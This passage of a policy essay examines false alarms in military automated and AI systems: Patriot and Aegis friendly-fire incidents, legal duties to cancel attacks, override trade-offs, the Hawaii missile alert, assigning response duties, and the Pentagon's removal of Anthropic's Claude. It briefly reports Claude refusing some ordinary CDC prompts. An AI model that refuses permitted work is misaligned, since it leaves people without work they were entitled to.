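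The attacks on the two friendly aircraft were among 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, so Hawley gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. This is the share of engagements that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate. The figure is rough because 11 engagements are so few that the result is consistent with a long-run share anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Defense Science Board found weaknesses well beyond the two crews. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that it had never been fixed for good. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and software to combine their tracks into a single picture of the sky, though officials tended to assume they shared one. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". An American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for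 an enemy missile system. The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this.

The immediate response was more drastic. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific approval for each shot, and a ballistic missile would often arrive before they could get it. In Hawley's view, this effectively removed the Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

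### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis combat system, like the Army's Patriot, is older automation that can fire without human input while a person retains the power to stop it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy paper, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the two services nevertheless organised their crews very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot, while the Navy preferred to have people decide. Several qualified sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

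Aegis crews can also automate one task without automating the rest. Separate sets of rules govern IFF queries, identification and the removal of false tracks from the screen. In one firing mode, the software picks out threats but a person must fire, while in another it fires by itself at anything that meets set conditions. A captain can therefore let the software clear echoes from bad weather without letting it fire.

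In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned its crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come, it told them, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that applied this rule to the Tornado would have fired as well.

Involving more people has not prevented disasters at sea. Before USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. One missile hit the first jet after its crew had ejected, and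 the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second. The known causes were human errors and faults in older equipment, not AI.

The Gettysburg's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks. Sailors on watch did not know IFF was down at the time, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, although they blamed the captain most. Evidently a crew can trust its equipment too much even in a service that teaches crews to doubt it. A few disasters cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because batteries and ships face different threats and air traffic.

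Nobody stopped the shooting promptly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the strike group first sensed trouble when its military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what had appeared to be a missile. Then somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the first aircraft, but it might have protected the second.

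U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of integrated training between the cruiser Gettysburg and the strike group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The release also cites the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake.

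### The duty to cancel an attack

The law can require an override. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, if a drone crew sees children in the yard of a building listed as a barracks, it must stop the strike while it still can and find out what the building is.

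The article sets a less specific duty for operations at sea or in the air, requiring "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. The article protects civilians, not friendly aircrew, so it would not have covered the Tornado or either F/A-18 case.

The duty applies only once the mistake "becomes apparent", and it is unclear what this means when evidence is spread across many systems. A recent photograph might show a playground while the officer approving the strike sees only a name on a list. On a narrow reading, the mistake becomes apparent only when someone involved in the attack sees the photograph. That reading would still not excuse the officer for failing to look, because the separate duty to verify the target applies before the attack.

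When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and practical ability to do so. On this view, nobody has a duty to stop a missile that accepts no commands after launch, whatever they learn later, so the legal constraints apply to the decision to launch it.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, still applies to these three. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that every party to a conflict must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. The US government has criticised that study's methods and does not accept the whole protocol as custom. But the precautions for protecting civilians in the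 Pentagon's law of war manual include cancelling or suspending an attack because of new information. An American crew that learns it is about to hit a school therefore has no serious legal argument for continuing, though lawyers may disagree about how much checking it had to do beforehand.

### When an override stops a correct response

The main objection to easy overrides is that people will also use them to stop correct responses. Suppose a force fires only when two independent sensors agree. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, this left 9.8 true alarms and 1.0 false alarm. Suppose too that crews can stop 80 per cent of the wrong shots at the last moment, but also stop 10 per cent of the right ones. As before, a wrong shot kills 150 people in an airliner, and a missile that nobody intercepts kills 50 sailors. Assume the interceptor never misses.

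Lives saved by stopping wrong shots: 0.8 × 150 = 120

Lives lost by stopping right shots: 0.98 × 50 = 49

The override saves 71 lives on balance. It would remain worthwhile until crews stopped about a quarter of the right shots.

In a very heavy raid, with 1,000 hostile tracks among the 10,000, two sensors would confirm about 980 true alarms and 0.9 false ones. Crews who behaved the same way would save 108 lives and lose 4,900. The override would save more lives than it lost only if crews stopped fewer than about one correct shot in 450. The objection is therefore strong in a mass attack but much weaker on a quiet coast. Hawley likewise accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who supervise too closely.

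A force can avoid part of this conflict by making its first steps easy to undo. The naval base can close watertight doors, call the aircraft by radio and point a second radar at it, and still be able to fire. But a step that is harmless in one mode may not be in another, as happened with the order to make the Patriot launchers ready. Engineers need to check what each preparatory order does in every mode, and the display should warn an officer when making a launcher ready will cause it to fire.

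Commanders can also choose the default according to the mission. They might require approval for every shot beside a busy airport and allow automatic fire during a mass missile attack. Limits on place and time do not depend on how the system labels a target. For example, automatic fire could lapse after an hour unless a commander renewed it. Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which leave so little time to respond, would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Setting the mode in advance does risk leaving the battery in the wrong one during a surprise attack.

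Rehearsal could make overrides faster and more accurate. In a passage that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An exercise should mix false alarms with real attacks, and count both the correct shots a crew stops and the mistaken ones it allows. If every surprise is a friendly aircraft, crews will learn to hesitate. The exercise should also include the people who would have to give and hear the order to stop, something the Gettysburg and its strike group had little chance to practise.

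There is more evidence that a lack of rehearsal is dangerous than that rehearsal works. After 2003 the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that friendly fire was still far too frequent in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The crews had prepared poorly for that test, so it does not show what good training could achieve. However, Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system through long periods when nothing happens. If that is right, commanders will prevent more wrong shots by choosing a suitable mode before a watch begins than by expecting the operator to intervene in the last few seconds.

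## Who must respond when the system is wrong

Even if the crew at the naval base hold fire and the light aircraft lands safely, fleet headquarters may still believe the base is under attack. Other bases run the same software, which will probably classify the next slow aircraft without a transponder as a missile too. When the computer runs out of storage, it may overwrite the radar recording that could explain the score of 87.

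### Eight tasks

After a false alarm, somebody has to question the alarm, stop the action, retract the warning, warn other users of the system, preserve the records, find the cause, change the system and take responsibility for any harm. Public debate is mostly about who is responsible for the harm, but several of the other tasks must be done much sooner.

The operator can react in seconds but has little authority, while the commander can stop the action. The programme office, which buys and manages the system for the military, knows which units run which version and can restrict it everywhere, though this may take hours or days. The supplier knows how the software was built and whether other customers have had the same fault, but it cannot give orders to military units. An independent investigator, such as an inspector general, has the least to lose from an embarrassing answer, but arrives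 last and depends on the evidence others have kept.

Matching the tasks to people with the knowledge, authority and time to do them gives roughly this division:

| Task | Best owner | Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the alarm | Operator | Sees the evidence first | Seconds |
| Stop the action | Commander, or the operator if the commander is out of reach | Controls the forces | Before the shot or boarding |
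| Retract the warning | Whoever issued it | Knows who received it | Minutes |
| Warn other users | Programme office | Knows who has the same version | Hours |
| Preserve the records | A named officer in the unit | Is closest to the data | Before the system overwrites them |
| Find the cause | Independent investigator, with the supplier's help | Has no decision to defend | Days for a first answer, months for a full one |
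| Change the system | Programme office, through the supplier | Controls the contract and the settings | Depends on the fault |
| Answer for harm | Commander and government | Chose how to use the system, and can pay | After the inquiry |

The records may embarrass the unit that keeps them, so the system should also copy them automatically to a place where the unit cannot delete them. A supplier that led the inquiry into its own product would have a financial reason to blame the operator, but an investigator who cannot question the supplier may never learn why the software produced its label.

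Each task also needs one named owner and a deputy. If the watch officer, the commander and the programme office are all allowed to warn the other bases, each can reasonably assume that someone else has done it.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a warning on their phones that a ballistic missile was on its way. Human error caused the warning. No AI was involved, and no sensor had reported a launch. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates emergency alerts, published its inquiry that April.

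A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had run an unannounced drill during a shift change, playing the incoming staff a recorded message that was supposed to come from US Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". One warning officer later wrote that he had heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it.

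The agency discovered the mistake almost at once. By 8:09 it had told the governor, and by 8:10 it had confirmed with Pacific Command that there was no missile. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not correct it on phones that had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. A correction reached phones and broadcasters only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

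It therefore took about two minutes to doubt the alert, five to stop it and 38 to retract it. The FCC found that the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert and had not prepared a message. Staff had to work out which kind of alert they could use, consult the federal emergency agency, and then write the text. For most of that time the governor knew the alert was false, but he could not send the correction himself, and he later admitted he had not known the password to his Twitter account.

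Afterwards, the agency required two people to approve an alert and prepared a correction for any future false alert. The two-person rule makes a false alert less likely, but only a prepared correction would have shortened the 33 minutes between cancelling the alert and telling the public.

A military retraction has to reach everyone who received the false warning. Suppose a headquarters sends a false intelligence report to 40 offices and each copies it to three more, so that 160 offices have it. If the headquarters then sends a retraction to the original 40 and only half of them pass it on, 60 offices will still have the report without the correction. The false report about the Chinese ship had already spread across the US military when officials found the error.

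### What American rules assign

The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023 and replaced a 2012 text. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that it was still in force in May 2026. The White House allowed 90 days for an update, a period that ended by the end of September, but no newer version appears to be public.

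The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The armed services must train operators and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Engineers must retest the software after changing it. These rules cover questioning an alarm, stopping an action and part of changing a system, but they give much less guidance on who retracts a warning or tells other units about a fault.

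They also leave out decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this to a mistaken belief that software preserves human judgement so long as a person makes the final decision. They want the directive to make one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target or recommended lethal force. They would also require careful human review at each stage, logs that people can read, and a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare.

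The logs would be a clear improvement because investigators could see what the system had proposed and why a person accepted it. Naming one person is less useful if that person has no time to check each target. Retired general Michael Kurilla, quoted by Lyngaas, said that US Central Command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. At a thousand targets a day, one named officer responsible for them on each eight-hour shift would have 86 seconds per target. Giving each target ten minutes would take about seven officers on duty at all times.

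Adding decision-support software to a directive about weapons could also delay useful changes that have nothing to do with force. The same program may track fuel, plan convoys and propose targets, and every update would need a senior review. A separate rule could apply only when software identifies a target or recommends an attack. Either approach would fill the gap, as long as the duties depend on how people use the software.

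Some existing rules apply to decision-support software. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for the ability to switch off any deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, though they do not name the officer who must do it. American intelligence agencies require analysts to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty, whether or not they used AI. The law of war applies to commanders whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

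That statement identifies who is responsible but not how anyone should check an AI system's output, and officials told CNN that no single set of standards covers this. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that these officials described a decentralised effort, with tools and safety standards that vary across the government. One source complained of "no real guidance" about how human approval is meant to protect civilians and friendly forces when AI helps to choose targets. The sources are anonymous, and some commands may have good rules. But when a report moves between commands, its reader may assume that the author had to make checks that the author's command does not require.

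MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the HALO Act, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026 that would address some of these gaps. The act would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority, the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets, and officials to repeat their reviews after significant changes to the AI. It would also protect staff who report safety problems. As MeriTalk describes it, however, the commander's duty applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so it might not cover a strike with an ordinary bomb on a target that software proposed.

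### The supplier's part

The Pentagon argues that suppliers should stay out of military decisions. When it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms that barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

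The Pentagon and Anthropic were partly describing the same arrangement. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A federal judge in California found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. A ban on a category of use does not give a company a veto over each strike, but if the military had to call the company for an exception during an operation, the company would have a veto in that case. The Pentagon's principle is sound for stopping an action, because a crew with one minute to decide should not have to wait for a company.

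Finding the cause of a false alarm involves both the supplier and the military, because each knows things the other doesn't. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this division between Anthropic, the supplier, and the military. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after the military deployed it. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read those either. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model before use, while Anthropic answered their questions.

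If such a model invents a weapon in an intelligence summary, its supplier will not know unless somebody in the military reports it. The report must include the prompt, the documents the model read, its full answer and the exact version. A deployed model does not change by itself, so investigators can repeat the prompt, but only if the military has kept that version. Keeping old versions may be difficult for a department that wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

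An incident in 2025 shows how a supplier can help, although it was neither a military case nor a false alarm. Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of a government version. Users who saw only the refusals might not have guessed the cause. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with the government and other companies to let the agency use a suitable model.

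Suppliers may also hesitate to ask about a suspected failure if officials treat such questions as hostile. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation while speaking to another software company. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

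On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law defines such a risk as the danger that someone could sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

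The ruling is compatible with the finding that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. A supplier decides before delivery how a model will behave, and can build a new restriction into the next version. The appeals court also did not disagree with the August decision in California, which rejected a parallel designation under a narrower law about adversaries.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review goes further, suggesting that the ability to send software updates could now count as a risk. That would be a problem after a false alarm, when the military needs the supplier to send a correction. The ruling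 does not require the Pentagon to punish anyone for this, and the law still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over examining each use of Claude, so these conditions may not protect suppliers much.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk.

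At the end of February 2026, OpenAI said that under its agreement with the Pentagon, engineers with security clearances would help the government use its models and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. These engineers could examine a suspect output without taking classified material outside. The terms, which are not fully public, determine whether they may see the relevant prompts after a false alarm. The contract should settle this in advance and state that the engineers may explain and advise, while officers decide whether an operation continues.

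A Senate bill would require AI suppliers to report some risks to the Pentagon, but it would not require the military to tell suppliers about false alarms in the field. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the largest suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. The bill is mainly about theft, sabotage and spying, but a supplier might also have to report a dangerous tendency to raise false alarms. Seventy-two hours is too long if several units are using the same faulty model in a war.

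### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases, which involved older automation rather than AI, is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

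Military cases support the argument only in part, because armed forces evidently do not always hold the most junior person responsible, and sometimes they hold nobody responsible. An Army board did recommend a reprimand for the Patriot officer in the F/A-18 case, and Iran's final report on Flight 752 looked for military failings only in the operator's conduct. But US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes. In the Gettysburg case, investigators placed most of the blame on the captain.

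After the false alert in Hawaii, the agency dismissed the warning officer, and its head resigned. A state investigation reported that the officer had previously confused drills with real events. That is a fair reason to remove someone from the post, but it also raises the question of why supervisors had left the officer able to alert the whole state alone.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) describe a different incentive in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. An operator who overrides a system may take the blame if the override proves wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. This and Elish's account can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because operators may expect to escape blame by following the system and then discover at the inquiry that they do not. Either way, the expectation gives them a reason to follow it. Commanders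 can reduce that pressure by asking operators to give reasons for accepting an important alarm as well as for rejecting one.

The argument for holding commanders responsible is that they make many of the choices that leave operators with little control, including the mode, the staffing and the pace. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source who said of work on targets in Gaza that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". An officer judged that way can hardly spend hours checking one doubtful name. If only the operator is held responsible for the mistake, the person who set the measure has no reason to change it.

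Commanders can lack control too. A Patriot battery commander could not redesign the IFF system, and the commander who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have relied on a database that others had neglected for years. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Lyngaas interviewed, expects investigators of that strike to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. This is a good test for everyone in the chain, because an operator with ten seconds and one screen may have acted reasonably even if an official who knew about the fault for a year and left the system unchanged did not.

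Criminal law covers few of these cases. Under the international doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. But an operator's honest mistake is usually not a crime, and software does not count as a subordinate. When a false alarm causes harm, accountability will therefore in most cases mean discipline, a public explanation and compensation.

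Governments are better able to pay than operators. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Relatives of some victims had also sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected those claims in 1992 because the deaths occurred during combat.

American suppliers also have some protection outside combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design fault in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The warning requirement gives suppliers a good reason to disclose known faults. It is less clear how the test would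 apply to a language model, since nobody writes precise specifications for every answer.

People who fear punishment may also hide the cause of a failure. After serious aircraft accidents, the US military conducts separate safety and legal investigations. Safety investigators may promise not to use witnesses' statements to punish them, while legal investigators gather their own evidence. Separate investigations of AI failures would let an analyst admit to pasting in a chatbot's answer without reading the source, in time to warn other analysts. Legal investigators could still use the logs.

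### Telling another state

If ships sailed or aircraft took off because of a false alarm, a neighbouring state also needs to know that the alarm was false. The local commander can radio nearby ships, but only the national government can say authoritatively that no attack is planned. The supplier should have no part in this. The government can say that the forces moved because of a false warning and when they will return, and it does not need to explain the fault.

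In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately if its own missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not require either side to find the cause first. China is not a party to it.

A state can receive notice in time and still fail to pass it on to its own forces. Norway told Russia about its scientific rocket weeks before the launch in 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident two days later. India first cited a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Neither case involved AI or a false alarm from the launching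 state's own systems.

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Such a channel could carry a warning about a false alarm, but only if someone answers. The two countries have had a defence telephone link since 2008, yet China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both governments would need to decide which incidents require a call, how soon to make it, and which duty officers may speak before anyone knows the cause.

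Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, human involvement does not replace notification. People took part at every stage of the Chinese ship incident, including the preparations to board.

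Notifying the other state quickly may matter legally too. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force because it mistakenly but honestly believes it is under attack. Either way, a government can no longer claim that belief once it knows the alarm was false. For the naval base, the commander who sends the ships out needs to know which duty officer in the capital will call the neighbour, and that officer needs a number that somebody answers at night.

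## Why built-in reliance makes a system hard to withdraw

If the commander of the naval base switched off the software that mislabels light aircraft, the sailors would have to go back to plotting tracks by hand, and every program that takes data from the software would stop receiving it.

The best-documented case of a military withdrawing AI it relied on is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. The order arose from a dispute over terms of use, not from false alarms. The case therefore shows how hard removal is, but not how readily a military would remove a system that was making mistakes.

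### The removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's military contract at up to $200 million. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months, until the end of August, to phase the products out. The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the war.

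On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's technology. Her memo applied even to systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May.

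Many users did not want to comply with the order. In a March Reuters story carried by Air Force Times, staff and contractors said some colleagues were deliberately slow to replace Claude and others were preparing to return to it once the dispute was over. One contractor said the Pentagon's computer staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were complying because nobody wanted to lose a career over it. In some offices, staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

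Accounts differ on how much the military still used Claude in September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the end of the month, including for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to present the move as a success, while some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors, who may have known only part of the system.

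On 5 October, ten days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, an official announced that the department had stopped using the company's products. The removal had taken 220 days, 39 more than Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth first allowed. Technical dependence doesn't explain all of that time, because some offices were waiting for a settlement and others were slow with the paperwork. But the president and Hegseth both backed the order, and most efforts to remove a faulty system would have much less powerful supporters.

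### Skills and staff

People forget manual skills they don't use, and newcomers may never learn them. Suppose a quarter of the sailors at the naval base move to other posts each year. After three years with the software, only 42 per cent of the watch will have plotted tracks by hand there, even if none of them has forgotten how.

The Army saw a related problem with the Patriot, which uses older automation rather than AI. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that people learn a manual job by starting with simple cases and working up to hard ones. An automated system handles the simple cases itself, so a new operator may get little practice before having to take over a hard one. It also filters the information on the screen, so experienced operators can no longer find some of the evidence and beginners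 never learn which patterns matter.

Rebuilding expertise can take years. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that even entry-level expertise in a complex job takes 5,000 hours of practice. In 2006, American officers could qualify to control Patriot fire after about eight months, while their Israeli counterparts needed at least 31 months and American air traffic controllers 28 to 40. These figures are for learning a whole job, and a sailor who once plotted tracks well could probably relearn that skill much faster. But a force that discovers a fault after most of its experienced people have left may have to choose between keeping the system on and relying on beginners for a long time.

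Experience with one AI system may not carry over to its replacement. Users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers to double-check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that automation bias would be slightly more likely at first, because people would be watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

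Once staff have been reassigned, withdrawing a system leaves a shortage of people as well as skill. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that an Army headquarters matched a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people in exercises. The larger cell dates from the Iraq war, two decades earlier, so the comparison does not show that the Army moved 1,980 people to other work, but it does suggest how hard the fallback would be to staff. A commander who has planned a headquarters for 20 people has no desks, clearances or training places for the other 1,980, who may be needed within days.

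### Connected software and missing substitutes

A program's output often becomes another program's input. At the naval base, suppose the siren, the harbour barrier and the daily report to fleet headquarters all respond to scores of 80 or more. A replacement program might separate missiles from light aircraft better but use a different scale, giving most light aircraft 85 and most missiles 95. Engineers would have to change the threshold in all three places. If they forgot the barrier, it would close for nearly every light aircraft, making the replacement seem worse than the old program.

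Maven had this problem on a larger scale. Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Users also expected to lose the agents they had made for searching data.

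Maven's designers had planned for replacement, at least in image recognition. Probasco describes how a contractor, ECS Federal, regularly added and removed algorithm suppliers in a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Claude was harder to remove, probably in part because an image recogniser returns boxes and labels in a fixed format, whereas people can build a language model into their work in ways that no central office has planned. Some contractors might not even have known they used Claude, because it could be inside a product they had bought from another company.

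Before a replacement can run on a classified network, officials must certify that it is secure. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished removing Claude sooner than that, perhaps because it hurried the approvals or because new models could run inside software it had already certified. But reducing the checks to fix a false-alarm problem is risky, because the replacement could have a worse one that nobody has found.

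The delay is longest when no other supplier is ready. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model available on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael describing the "whoa moment" in January when the department's leaders realised that they depended on one company "without another alternative". A sole supplier is in a strong position if it denies a fault or asks for a high price to repair it, because the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave.

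### When the work outgrows the staff

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend ten hours a day checking the software's recommendations. Together they have 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, a day. They can spend an average of 12 minutes on each recommendation if the software makes 1,000 a day, but only 2.4 minutes if it makes 5,000.

Suppose also that a proper check takes 12 minutes, enough time to open a recent photograph and find the date of the record behind the recommendation. If the headquarters then discovers a fault that may have affected the last ten days of recommendations, the reviewers have to check them again.

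| Recommendations a day | Minutes for each | Reviewers needed for 12-minute checks | Days for 20 reviewers to recheck ten days' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 100 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the reviewers do nothing else. At 5,000 a day they would need seven weeks, during which any new recommendations would go unchecked.

Switching the software off would be harder still. If an analyst working by hand needs two hours to find and document one target, the 20 reviewers could produce 100 targets a day, and the headquarters would need 1,000 analysts to produce 5,000. A commander with only the 20 would have to accept a 98 per cent cut in output, and others may already have scheduled aircraft, crews and munitions for 5,000 targets a day.

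Public figures for American targeting fall in the same range. In the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, officials describe a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and then to 5,000 with language models. The last figure is probably what the system can process rather than what the forces hit, because 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran is an average of about 340 a day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Manson points out in an interview with Tech Policy Press that such a total need not be due to AI. An air force that has spent years preparing a target list can strike many targets on the first day of a war.

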